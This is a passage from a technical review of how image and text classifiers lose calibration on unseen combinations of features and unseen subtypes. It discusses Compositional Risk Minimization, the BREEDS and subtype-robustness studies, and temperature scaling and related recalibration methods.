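If all four cells were equally common, the log-odds would be $2x_1$. The extra term arises because every training example with $z_2=-1$ also had $z_1=+1$, so a negative $x_2$ counts as evidence for $z_1=+1$. The classifier is wrong with a confidence of only 0.53 at the centre of the missing cell, but 0.98 at $(-1,-3)$.

On the missing cell, the classifier's accuracy averages about 46% and its confidence about 0.81, a gap of roughly 0.35. This classifier is perfectly calibrated on the training distribution, and its weights have not grown through overtraining, so the missing cell alone is enough to cause the gap. The best classifier for all four cells has an accuracy of 84% and a mean confidence of 0.84 on the same inputs.

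### A correction that uses only the training cells

Compositional Risk Minimization (CRM), the method that Mahajan and colleagues propose, aims to recover this four-cell classifier from three cells of data. It assumes that the inputs for a combination $z=(z_1,\dots,z_m)$ follow an additive energy distribution:

$$p(x\mid z)=\frac{1}{Z(z)}\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{m}E_i(x,z_i)\right)$$

Each energy $E_i(x,z_i)$ is low when the input fits the value $z_i$ of attribute $i$. An input is likely under "cow on sand" if it fits both "cow" and "sand". $Z(z)$ makes the probabilities add up to one and can differ for every combination. The Gaussian example has this form.

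The first step is to train a classifier that predicts all the attributes jointly. Its probability for a combination seen in training is

$$\hat p(z\mid x)\propto\exp\left(-\sum_{i}\hat E_i(x,z_i)+\log\hat p(z)-\hat B(z)\right)$$

where $\hat p(z)$ is the share of training examples in that cell and $\hat B(z)$ is a learned offset, which takes the place of $\log Z(z)$. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the joint label. After training, the classifier has an energy for "cow" and an energy for "sand", so it can add them for a cow on sand, but it has no offset for that combination.

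The second step computes the missing offset by averaging over the training inputs:

$$B^{\star}(z)=\log E_{x\sim p}\left[\frac{\exp\left(-\sum_i\hat E_i(x,z_i)\right)}{\sum_{z'\in\mathcal Z^{\text{train}}}\exp\left(-\sum_i\hat E_i(x,z'_i)+\log\hat p(z')-\hat B(z')\right)}\right]$$

The denominator estimates how common the input is in training. Dividing by it cancels the effect of sampling from the training distribution, so the average estimates $Z(z)$, the total of the numerator over all possible inputs. CRM then replaces each combination's share of the training data with an assumed share of the test data, usually equal for all combinations, and applies a softmax over all combinations. Adding the probabilities of "cow on grass" and "cow on sand" gives the probability of "cow".

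Mahajan and colleagues prove that this works for combinations in the discrete affine hull of the training set. To find the hull, write each combination as a list of zeros and ones that marks its attribute values. A combination is in the hull if its list is a weighted sum of the training lists, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative. In Waterbirds, for example,

$$\text{waterbird on land}=\text{landbird on land}-\text{landbird on water}+\text{waterbird on water}$$

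and the energies satisfy the same equation. If the data have additive energies, the joint classifier matches the training probabilities exactly and the test shares are known, the output of CRM equals the true test probabilities for every combination in the hull. That guarantees calibration over the test distribution as well as the best possible accuracy. However, a gap can still remain within a single cell, because the cell is defined partly by the correct label, which an input may not settle.

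This guarantee does not extend outside the hull. Mahajan and colleagues show that some additive models fit every training cell perfectly but are wrong on a cell outside the hull. If the training data contain only cows on grass and camels on sand, the hull contains only those two cells, so CRM has no guarantee for a cow on sand.

The hull grows quickly as more combinations are added. With $m$ attributes of $d$ values each, a random sample of $2c(md+d\log d)$ combinations is enough for the hull to cover the whole grid with probability above $1-1/c$, provided $d$ is large enough. For ten attributes with ten values each, the formula gives about 2,500 of the ten billion combinations for a 90% chance of full coverage.

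The next table compares worst-group accuracies with one cell withheld. Supervised logit adjustment, an earlier method, shifts the logits to account for the group labels. The last column shows results for CRM with the learned offsets instead of the computed ones.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Supervised logit adjustment | CRM | CRM without computed offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 77.3% | 78.7% | 55.7% |
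| CelebA | 39.0% | 57.4% | 81.8% | 58.9% |
| MetaShift | 60.5% | 63.0% | 73.4% | 58.7% |
| MultiNLI | 7.5% | 55.0% | 58.7% | 30.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.9% | 65.6% | 67.9% | 52.4% |
| NICO++ | 35.3% | 33.0% | 40.3% | 31.0% |

CRM does much better than ordinary training on every dataset except NICO++, where the five-point difference is close to its standard error of 4.3 points. CRM's lead over logit adjustment is large on CelebA and MetaShift but small on Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The drop in the last column shows that the additive form isn't enough without the computed offset.

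It is less clear that these classifiers are calibrated. The theorem requires each group's real share of the test set, but the reported results assume equal shares. When Mahajan and colleagues used the real shares on CelebA, average accuracy rose from 91.1% to 94.3%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 81.8% to 34.1%. The version with the higher worst-group accuracy is therefore not the one that should be calibrated on that test set according to the theorem.

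CRM also needs a label for every attribute of every training example. Someone who doesn't know that the background matters can't label it.

### Training on two cells that conflict at test time

In a set of experiments on text, researchers trained classifiers on only two of the four combinations of two features, as with cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier, trained to separate Spanish computer code from English prose, was tested on Spanish prose and English code, and it sorted them by language. The researchers repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, such as formal style, capital letters or false statements. For each pair, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input.

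Unlike the benchmark studies, these experiments recorded log-odds. For features $A$ and $B$, let $D(A,B)$ be the average log-odds in favour of the answer that $A$ suggests, taken over the two conflicting cells. One number per feature predicts it fairly well:

$$D(A,B)\approx s_A-s_B$$

Each feature $A$ has a fitted strength $s_A$. The difference between two features' strengths predicts which one will win, much as the difference between two chess ratings predicts the result of a match. Strengths fitted without a given pair correctly predicted the winner in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes.

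For probes, a short calculation explains why. Suppose the features add $\pm a$ and $\pm b$ to the average activations, so the two training cells lie at $a+b$ and $-(a+b)$. A simple linear probe points along $a+b$. It scores a conflicting example at $a-b$ as

$$(a+b)\cdot(a-b)=\|a\|^2-\|b\|^2$$

which is the same difference of squares as in the two-cue example. The cross terms cancel even if $a$ and $b$ are not at right angles. Fine-tuning changes the activations themselves, and there the size of a feature's effect on the original activations was a poorer guide to its strength.

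With two possible answers, log-odds convert directly to confidence. When the fine-tuned models clearly favored one cue over the other, the margin was 10 to 30 in log-odds, and log-odds of 10 correspond to a confidence of 0.99995. One fine-tuned model had learned to separate emotional false passages from neutral true ones. Given a neutral passage in which every sentence was false, it answered "not emotional" with log-odds of 5.6, a confidence of 0.996. Average log-odds can include some uncertain predictions, but margins this large mean that the models were often almost certain even though the two cues disagreed.

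Whether the classifiers were overconfident depends on which feature the labels were meant to represent, as with the camel on grass in the two-cue example. If both features are equally likely to be the intended one, a classifier will be right half the time on examples where the features conflict, so a confidence near 1 is too high by about 0.5.

Models were not reliably uncertain when features were evenly matched, either. In the two-cue example, equal cues cancel and confidence falls to 0.5, but in about 40% of the fine-tuning runs on nearly equal features, the model used neither feature and gave the same confident answer to almost every input.

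Adding a third cell, labelled by the weaker feature, moved nearly every classifier 10 to 20 units towards that feature. The fourth cell is in the affine hull of the other three, so an additive model could in principle predict its label. Classifiers with ordinary training got the fourth cell right in 69% of cases and consistently failed when the difference in strength was above about 12.7. Many of the failures involved false statements, which were among the weakest features.

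These results need replication. An automated research system did most of the work. According to the write-up, the overall story has about an 80% chance of being right, but at least one conclusion is probably wrong.

### When the combination has its own label

When every combination of attributes has its own label, withholding a combination removes all training examples of its class. A waterbird on land, by contrast, belongs to a class that the network has often been trained to predict. In *Complexity Induction*, Abramov (2026) generated pictures of three shapes in four colours, gave each of the 12 combinations its own output, such as "red-circle", and left two combinations out of training. In every run, a small convolutional network correctly classified more than 99% of the pictures of trained combinations and none of the withheld ones.

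The 0% accuracy on red circles is close to guaranteed. The target for "red-circle" is 0 on every training picture, so training with cross-entropy always pushes that logit down. The network may represent red circles well and still never choose that label. An accuracy of 0% is also compatible with both low and high confidence. With 12 classes, a network could split its probability almost evenly or give 0.99 to "red-triangle", and its accuracy would be 0% either way.

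Abramov then replaced the usual targets with mixed targets, which give some probability to labels that share a word with the correct label. Over 80 runs, accuracy on the withheld combinations averaged 70.8% for red circles and 56.7% for yellow triangles, though individual runs ranged from below 10% to above 90%. With a different pair of combinations withheld, accuracy averaged 41.9% for green circles and 0.2% for blue triangles.

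As written, the formula for the mixed targets gives some probability to the withheld labels. For a picture of a red triangle, the target is 35% for "red-triangle", 17% for "yellow-triangle" and 6% for "red-circle". The network therefore learns when to raise the outputs for yellow triangles and red circles, even though the training set contains neither. A network that matched the mixed targets exactly would also be severely underconfident, because it would classify every red triangle correctly with a confidence of only 0.35.

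A further test located the problem in the last layer. Abramov trained a network on ordinary targets, then retrained only the last layer on mixed targets. Average accuracy on the first withheld pair was 77.3%, about as good as full training with mixed targets. Ordinary training had therefore separated colour and shape to some extent. Adding copies of training pictures with wrong labels that shared a word with the correct one raised accuracy to 91.1%. Adding the same number of copies with random labels lowered it to 61.3%.

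Research on compositional zero-shot learning, the task of recognizing new pairs of attributes and objects, deals with the same problem by adding a bias to the logits of all unseen pairs. *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?* (2026), a paper on recognizing actions, explains that these logits are naturally lower because training never optimized them.

Researchers call this step "calibration", although it does not involve matching confidence to accuracy. In the usual protocol, which *WARM-CAT* (2026) follows, the experimenter varies the bias from minus to plus infinity and plots accuracy on seen pairs against accuracy on unseen ones. The best unseen accuracy occurs when the bias is so large that the model never predicts a seen pair.

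Even with that help, the highest unseen accuracies among the methods that *Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2026) compares are only 42.8%, 55.4% and 77.8% on three datasets. On the first, C-GQA, ruling out every seen pair still leaves 922 wrong unseen labels. The bias is the same for all unseen pairs, so it can't change their order. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in a Target Domain by Generalizing Basic Visual Factors* (2022) also objects that choosing the size of the bias requires examples of unseen combinations. CRM instead computes a separate offset for each combination from training data alone.

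### Predicting each attribute separately

A network with one output per attribute value avoids the problem of untrained labels, because it can predict "red" and "circle" even if its training data had no red circles. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 such vision models, with cross-entropy on each attribute, and tested them on withheld combinations from six datasets.

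They also varied how far the withheld combinations were from the training data. Their similarity index $c$ is the minimum number of attribute values that a test combination shares with its closest training combination. Suppose the attributes are size, shape and colour, and the test picture shows a small blue cube. At $c=2$, training includes pictures that match it in two attributes, such as small orange cubes. At $c=1$, the closest training picture may match in only one.

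Accuracy generally fell as $c$ fell. On two of the datasets, most models were almost perfect when test combinations shared at least two values with a training combination, but struggled at $c=1$. A network can pass the easier test by treating "small cube" as a single feature, because it has seen small cubes in other colours, but it can't do this at $c=1$. Two studies that both withhold combinations can therefore report very different accuracies because they use different values of $c$.

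Camposampiero and colleagues then compared three designs based on ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. The first was the ordinary network. The second used a separate network for each attribute, which added 300% to 600% to the number of parameters. The third, an Attribute Invariant Network, gave each attribute its own first layer and shared most of the rest of the network, which added at most 16%. The table gives accuracy on withheld combinations for four of the datasets.

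| Dataset | Ordinary network | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

An answer counts as correct here only if every attribute is right, which makes low accuracy figures harder to interpret. If a network predicts five attributes and gets each right 85% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right only 44% of the time. A confidence of 0.85 in each attribute would still be perfectly calibrated.

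The idea behind the new design is attribute invariance, which Camposampiero and colleagues define as a logit staying the same when the other attributes change. If all the animal logits were invariant, a cow would get the same margin on sand as on grass, as in the orthogonality result of Uselis and colleagues, and the high confidence would be justified. The new design doesn't enforce this. It only stops the labels of one attribute from changing another attribute's first layer, so the animal's first layer can still learn to respond to the ground if the ground helps predict the animal.

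## Experiments that withhold subtypes of known classes

Researchers have also withheld some subtypes of a class from training, then measured a network's confidence and accuracy on them. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from pictures of poodles and terriers and then be tested on Dalmatians. The right answer is still "dog", so researchers can compare confidence with accuracy, as they can with a cow on sand.

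Withholding subtypes is related to compositional shift but isn't a pure case of it. If breed is an attribute, "Dalmatian" is a new value rather than a new combination of known values. Some unseen subtypes may combine features the network has learned from other animals, while others may have features it never learned. The datasets don't label these features, so researchers can't separate the two cases in the results.

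### The BREEDS benchmark

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) includes an early subtype test. The test used networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with the last layer retrained to predict 25 broad types, such as "bird". The networks did noticeably worse on subtypes from outside the 1,000 classes.

In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) turned the idea into a controlled benchmark. They grouped ImageNet classes into broader ones and randomly assigned half of each broad class's subtypes to training and half to testing. They started from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, but had to rearrange it because it groups visually different things, such as umbrellas and roofs, which are both "coverings". The tasks are Entity-13, Entity-30, Living-17 and Non-living-26, each named for its number of broad classes. Living-17 and Non-living-26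 have only four subtypes per class, two for training and two for testing.

Santurkar and colleagues checked that people could still do the tasks. They showed crowd workers example pictures from two unnamed classes and asked them to sort pictures of unseen subtypes into the two groups. The workers were only slightly less accurate than on familiar subtypes, and for Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error.

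In most cases, the accuracy of trained networks fell by more than 30% on the new subtypes. Retraining only the last layer on these subtypes recovered part of the loss, so the earlier layers had learned some features useful for classifying them. Training on noisy or deliberately perturbed images increased the share of accuracy retained under the shift by at most a few percentage points.

### Accuracy and confidence side by side

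Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, repeated such tests and also measured calibration. Each broad class has seen subtypes, which occur in training, and unseen subtypes, which do not. They divided the pictures of seen subtypes into one set for training, one for choosing the model and fitting any recalibration, and one for testing. They used the unseen subtypes only for testing, except in one diagnostic experiment. The networks started from random weights and learned to predict only the broad class.

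The study covers five datasets:

- ImageNet-25 uses the 25 broad types from the 2019 test, with 383 seen subtypes and 3,872 unseen ones.
- Living-17 and Non-living-26 come from BREEDS.
- iNaturalist-25 contains 25 biological orders, with 3,427 seen species and as many unseen ones.
- CIFAR-100 has 20 broad classes, with three seen and two unseen subtypes in each.

Su and colleagues trained three convolutional networks of increasing depth (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and ConvNeXt-T. On CIFAR-100, they used only AlexNet and ResNet-18. For each network they computed three gaps between the seen subtypes $\mathcal S$ and the unseen subtypes $\mathcal U$:

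$$\Delta_{\text{acc}}=\text{acc}_{\mathcal S}-\text{acc}_{\mathcal U},\qquad \Delta_{\text{conf}}=\bar c_{\mathcal S}-\bar c_{\mathcal U},\qquad \Delta_{\text{cal}}=\text{ECE}_{\mathcal U}-\text{ECE}_{\mathcal S}$$

Here $\bar c$ is the mean confidence. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points, so 21.7 corresponds to 0.217 on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, seen → unseen | Mean confidence, seen → unseen | ECE, seen → unseen |
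|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | ResNet-50 | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 2.5 → 21.7 |
| Living-17 | ResNet-50 | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 4.5 → 27.6 |
| Non-living-26 | ResNet-50 | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 4.4 → 26.5 |
| iNaturalist-25 | ResNet-50 | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 10.3 → 19.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 84.7% → 44.8% | 90.9% → 78.5% | 6.2 → 33.8 |

On ImageNet-25, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by about 30 points, but its confidence fell by only about 11. Its mean confidence on unseen subtypes exceeded its accuracy by 21.6 points, almost exactly its ECE on those subtypes, so nearly all of the miscalibration was overconfidence.

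Across all the networks, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on ImageNet-25, the BREEDS tasks and CIFAR-100, but only by 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist-25. Confidence fell by 2 to 16 points, and ECE rose by 5 to 28 points. The iNaturalist networks were already poorly calibrated on seen species. Their calibration error on seen species was about half of that on unseen species for ResNet-50, and about three quarters for ViT-B/16 (21.8 versus 29.0 points).

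These results don't depend on the choice of bins. Half of ResNet-50's predictions on unseen ImageNet-25 subtypes fell into the top confidence bin, where averaging can hide miscalibration. But when Su and colleagues used bins with equal numbers of predictions, no calibration gap changed by more than 0.7 points. Every network also scored worse on unseen subtypes under two proper scoring rules, which don't use bins.

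Su and colleagues describe confidence as barely tracking accuracy. That description fits iNaturalist-25 better than Non-living-26, where ResNet-50's confidence fell by 16 points. Each published figure comes from a single training run. Su and colleagues report similar gaps in a second run with different starting weights, but that run used the same division into seen and unseen subtypes. A brief search found no replication by another group.

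An older experiment supports the same conclusion, although Su and colleagues present theirs as the first systematic study. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem (2018) trained ResNet-18 to tell mammals, birds, fish, and reptiles and amphibians apart, then tested it on unseen subtypes of each. The error rate rose from 10.4% to 29.1% and ECE from 4.8 to 18.7 points. On the simpler task of telling cats from dogs, unseen breeds raised ECE from 1.0 to 7.8 points. They had pretrained their network on photographs of places, so the effect isn't limited to networks that start from random weights.

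### Unseen subtypes compared with corrupted pictures

Confidence often falls less than accuracy when the test data change, so Su and colleagues checked whether unseen subtypes are a special case. They applied 15 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and noise, each at five levels of severity, to test pictures of seen subtypes. For each corruption, they interpolated between levels to find the severity that reduced accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes did. They then compared the losses in confidence, averaging over all the corruptions that could be matched.

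| Dataset | Corruptions matched | Confidence lost to corruption | Confidence lost to unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 14 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| Living-17 | 11 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Non-living-26 | 11 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNaturalist-25 | 3 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Average | | 17.3 | 9.9 |

The comparison shows that confidence doesn't depend only on how much accuracy a network loses. Corruption also worsened calibration. On ImageNet-25, it lowered accuracy by about 30 points and confidence by 18.6 points, so the gap between them grew by about 12 points, compared with about 19 for unseen subtypes.

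Matching the average loss in accuracy also doesn't ensure that the loss is distributed the same way across classes. Unseen subtypes lowered accuracy by 91 points for "big cat" but only 3 for "dog", and corruption may lower it more evenly. Su and colleagues ran this comparison only on ResNet-50, so it is unknown whether the other architectures would show the same difference.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) had earlier found a similar pattern with another network, DenseNet-121. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, they tested how well a network's mean confidence predicts its accuracy on new data, measuring the error as the size of the gap between the two. On Living-17, after temperature scaling, the error averaged 10.5 points for corrupted and otherwise altered pictures of seen subtypes, and 26.1 points for unseen subtypes. The other three BREEDS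 tasks also had much larger errors on unseen subtypes.

Garg and colleagues didn't match the two groups for accuracy, but another of their tests partly makes up for this. They predicted accuracy on Living-17 from the drop in mean confidence, first directly and then with a line fitted to corrupted pictures of seen subtypes. On unseen subtypes, the fitted line cut the average prediction error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, so the relation between confidence and accuracy under corruption carried over only in part.

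### Whether confidence still ranks predictions

Even an overconfident network is useful if its wrong answers have lower confidence than its right ones, because a user can then reject the least confident answers. Su and colleagues measured this with AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25, AUROC fell from 0.93 on seen subtypes to 0.78 on unseen ones. The drops were similar on the BREEDS tasks and CIFAR-100 but smaller on iNaturalist-25, from 0.90 to 0.85.

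They also report the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among the most confident answers, averaged over every possible number of answers kept. On ImageNet-25, it rose 18-fold, from 0.011 to 0.196. Most of this rise could come from the lower accuracy alone, because even a perfect ranking would give an area of about 0.004 with 91.0% of answers correct and 0.090 with 60.7% correct, a 21-fold rise. The AUROC is therefore better evidence that the ranking itself got worse.

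### Recalibration and novelty scores

A developer usually has labelled pictures of seen subtypes but none of unseen ones. Su and colleagues therefore fitted temperature scaling and vector scaling to seen subtypes and tested them on both seen and unseen subtypes. Temperature scaling uses one number for all logits, while vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset. The table shows the ECE for ResNet-50.

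| Dataset | Subtypes | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | Seen | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| | Unseen | 21.7 | 17.8 | 16.6 |
| Living-17 | Seen | 4.5 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| | Unseen | 27.6 | 19.6 | 25.3 |
| Non-living-26 | Seen | 4.4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| | Unseen | 26.5 | 18.7 | 25.0 |
| iNaturalist-25 | Seen | 10.3 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| | Unseen | 19.3 | 8.3 | 12.5 |

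Temperature scaling lowered the error on unseen subtypes by 18% to 57%, with the largest improvement on iNaturalist-25. Much of the error there came from general overconfidence, which also appeared on the seen species. Vector scaling did better than temperature scaling only on ImageNet-25. Neither method closed the gap for any of the five architectures on these four datasets.

The main obstacle is choosing the right temperature. The temperature fitted to seen subtypes was between 1.2 and 1.7. When Su and colleagues fitted it using the labels of unseen subtypes, it was about 2 to 3. These higher temperatures reduced ECE on unseen subtypes to between 2 and 5 points, but raised it to about 10 points on seen subtypes because they made the network underconfident there.

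A developer could use a different temperature for each group only if they could tell which pictures show unseen subtypes. Su and colleagues tried three out-of-distribution scores on ResNet-50. Confidence separated seen from unseen subtypes with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.74 on ImageNet-25 and the BREEDS tasks, and 0.56 on iNaturalist-25. An energy score, which combines all the logits, did about as well. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of pictures of seen subtypes, confidence correctly flagged only 12% to 16% of pictures of unseen subtypes on ImageNet-25 and the BREEDS tasks, and 6% on iNaturalist-25.

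The remaining score was the distance from a picture's features to the nearest class centre in the training data. Its AUROC was about 0.46, so unseen subtypes tended to score as slightly less novel than seen ones. Su and colleagues attribute this to training on broad labels, which pulls together the features of all subtypes in a class. This is consistent with neural collapse, in which the features of a class converge on their average.

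Li and Hoiem had encountered the same problems earlier. In their experiment with animals, temperature scaling reduced ECE on unseen subtypes from 18.7 to 11.8 points, and averaging ten calibrated networks reduced it to 8.0. They also let the temperature rise with a novelty score, but the fitting procedure usually gave that score no weight, perhaps because the fitting data contained too little novelty.

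### Pretraining and the number of subtypes seen

Pretraining helped more than changing the labels used in training. On ImageNet-25, Su and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 trained from scratch with one pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include none of the unseen subtypes, and trained only a new last layer. Accuracy still fell by close to 30 points on unseen subtypes, but confidence fell by 14.5 points instead of 11.2, and the calibration gap shrank from 19.2 to 12.8 points. The distance score also became useful, with an AUROC of 0.75. In a separate test on CIFAR-100 and the BREEDS tasks, first training networks from scratch to recognize the seen subtypes individually changed the calibration gap by less than 6 points.

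*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* also found better calibration in networks that started from large pretrained models, including on Living-17 and Entity-30. However, the pretraining images may have included the withheld subtypes, so this is weaker evidence about subtypes the networks have never seen.

Calibration also depended on how varied a class was in training. ImageNet-25 has between 1 and 117 seen subtypes per class, and ResNet-50 was generally less overconfident on unseen subtypes of the more varied classes (rank correlation −0.82).

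| Class | Seen subtypes | Accuracy, seen → unseen | ECE, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0% → 5.3% | 2.1 → 80.6 |
| Fungus | 1 | 70.9% → 17.3% | 17.2 → 56.3 |
| Fruit | 13 | 92.7% → 71.7% | 2.2 → 11.4 |
| Bird | 34 | 97.7% → 91.3% | 1.5 → 3.5 |
| Dog | 117 | 98.7% → 96.0% | 1.4 → 2.2 |

The big cats are an extreme case. The network misclassified almost all the unseen ones, with a mean confidence of about 86%. The 25 classes also include "cat", so part of this failure may come from the boundary between these two similar classes.

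Su and colleagues link the pattern to the inflated training margins that Lyu and colleagues found in small classes, but an unseen subtype has no training margins. The correlation also doesn't separate the effect of having more subtypes from the effect of having more training pictures, since each seen subtype adds about 1,300 pictures on average.

To separate them, Su and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on one to four subtypes per class while keeping the number of pictures per class fixed. The last column below is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which approximates mean confidence if nearly all the calibration error is again overconfidence.

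| Seen subtypes per class | Accuracy on unseen subtypes | ECE on unseen subtypes | Approximate mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.1% | 32.5 | 59% |
| 2 | 35.9% | 32.2 | 68% |
| 3 | 44.4% | 27.8 | 72% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 25.8 | 72% |

More varied training therefore reduced miscalibration even without more pictures. Between the first row and the last, the network's confidence on unseen subtypes rose by about 13 points, but its accuracy rose by almost 20.

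## How this differs from calibration under other shifts

Most research on calibration under shift concerns changes other than new combinations of familiar features. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) reported that calibration tends to get worse as test data move further from the training data, and that good calibration on ordinary test data does not guarantee good calibration under shift. Researchers have since proposed many remedies but tested most of them only on artificially corrupted images.

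### A comparison across eight tasks

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues tested remedies on more realistic shifts in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 classifiers on the following tasks.

| Task | Classes | What changes at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 17 | Subtypes of each class |
| Entity-30 | 30 | Subtypes of each class |
| CameLyon | 2 | Staining of tissue slides |
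| CXR | 2 | Chest X-ray scanners, patients and share of disease |
| RETINA | 5 | Eye-imaging equipment, patients and share of disease |
| EMBED | 4 | Mammography scanners |
| iCam | 182 | Locations of wildlife cameras and mix of species |
| DomainNet | 345 | Paintings, sketches and clip art instead of photographs |

None of these tasks withholds a combination of attributes. Living-17 and Entity-30 come closest because they withhold subtypes.

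Roschewitz and colleagues compared ordinary cross-entropy with several changes to the training loss. Label smoothing replaces the target $y$ with $(1-\lambda)y+\lambda/K$, so each of the $K$ classes gets a little probability. Entropy regularization subtracts $\alpha$ times the prediction's entropy from the loss, which favors less certain predictions. Without recalibration, using both together with $\lambda=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.1$ gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On Living-17 and Entity-30, the ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither change was as consistent alone. After recalibration, no training loss consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy.

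For single classifiers, the most effective recalibration mixed pictures from a texture dataset, unrelated to the task, into the ordinary calibration data. There was about one texture for every ten ordinary pictures, and each texture had a target of equal probability for every class. With this addition, simple temperature scaling did at least as well as energy-based calibration, a newer method designed for shifted data. The textures helped even with medical images, which look nothing like them.

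A two-class example shows how this can work. Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 calibration pictures a margin of 5 and is right on 950 of them. Temperature scaling then sets its confidence to 0.95, which requires a temperature of 1.7. Adding 100 textures with the same margin and a target of 0.5 for each class lowers the best single confidence for all 1,100 images to 1,000/1,100, or 0.91, and raises the temperature to 2.2. If shifted pictures have a margin of 4 and an accuracy of 0.80, the classifier's confidence on them drops from 0.91 to 0.86, which is closer to its accuracy. But the classifier is now underconfident by 0.04 on ordinary pictures.

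Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on ordinary data across five tasks, including Living-17 and Entity-30. Su and colleagues found the same trade-off when they fitted a temperature to unseen subtypes.

Combining the predictions of three classifiers also improved calibration under shift. On shifted data, recalibrating each classifier before combining them worked better than recalibrating the combined prediction, although recalibrating afterwards was often better on ordinary data. In these ensembles, adding textures often made calibration worse on both kinds of data. The best results came from ensembles of classifiers that started from large pretrained models, and a check on model size indicated that the benefit came from the pretraining rather than the larger networks.

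### What one temperature can change

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In temperature scaling, the developer chooses the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled data held out from training. Guo and colleagues present the method as a simpler form of Platt scaling, which fits a multiplier and an offset to the score of a two-class model. They assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution, which is no longer true when the test data contain a new combination of familiar features.

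With two classes, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-m/T})$, where $m$ is the predicted-class margin and $T$ is the temperature. At any temperature, an input with a larger margin has a higher confidence. In the two-cue example, the confidence for the camel on grass therefore stays just below that for the ordinary cow on grass.

| Temperature | Cow on grass (logit 10) | Camel on grass (logit 8) |
|---|---|---|
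| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.9997 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

If the label names the animal, the classifier is right about the cow and wrong about the camel. A temperature of 20 makes the confidence on the camel less misleading, but it also leaves the classifier with low confidence on the cow, which it always gets right.

A more flexible method, such as isotonic regression, could treat logits of 8 and 10 very differently because it fits a step function from the classifier's output to observed accuracy. But it needs labelled calibration examples to learn that predictions with a logit of 8 are often wrong. A slightly blurred cow on grass may also have a logit of 8, and any method that uses only the logit must give it the same confidence as the camel.

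With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. For example, in a problem with 100 classes, one picture's top logit might exceed a single rival's by 3, with all other classes negligible, which gives a confidence of 0.95. Another picture's top logit might exceed those of 99 equal rivals by 8, which gives 0.97. At a temperature of 2, these confidences fall to 0.82 and 0.36, so the first picture now has the higher one. The order changes because the rival logits have a different pattern in each picture, and that difference need not have anything to do with a missing cue.

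Some methods choose a separate temperature for each input. Energy-based calibration computes it from $-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, so two pictures with the same logits still get the same confidence. Density-aware calibration uses the distance between a picture's features and the nearest training features. Roschewitz and colleagues found that this method helped substantially on EMBED, made calibration worse on CameLyon with some recalibration methods, and had little effect on Living-17 or Entity-30.

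### Giving some training examples more weight

Importance weighting is a standard correction for covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes. Let $p(x)$ be the training density of an input and $q(x)$ its test density. For any loss $\ell$,

$$E_q[\ell(x,y)]=E_p\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x,y)\right]$$

provided that $p(x)>0$ wherever $q(x)>0$. This is the overlap condition. When it holds, a developer can use weighted training or calibration examples to estimate the loss on test data, and can fit a temperature to that estimate.

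*Expectation Consistency Loss* points out that large weights make the estimate unstable. Suppose cows on sand make up 1% of 1,000 calibration pictures but half of the test pictures. Each of the ten calibration pictures of cows on sand gets a weight of 50, and together they carry half the total weight. The usual formula then gives the whole weighted set an effective sample size of about 40 pictures.

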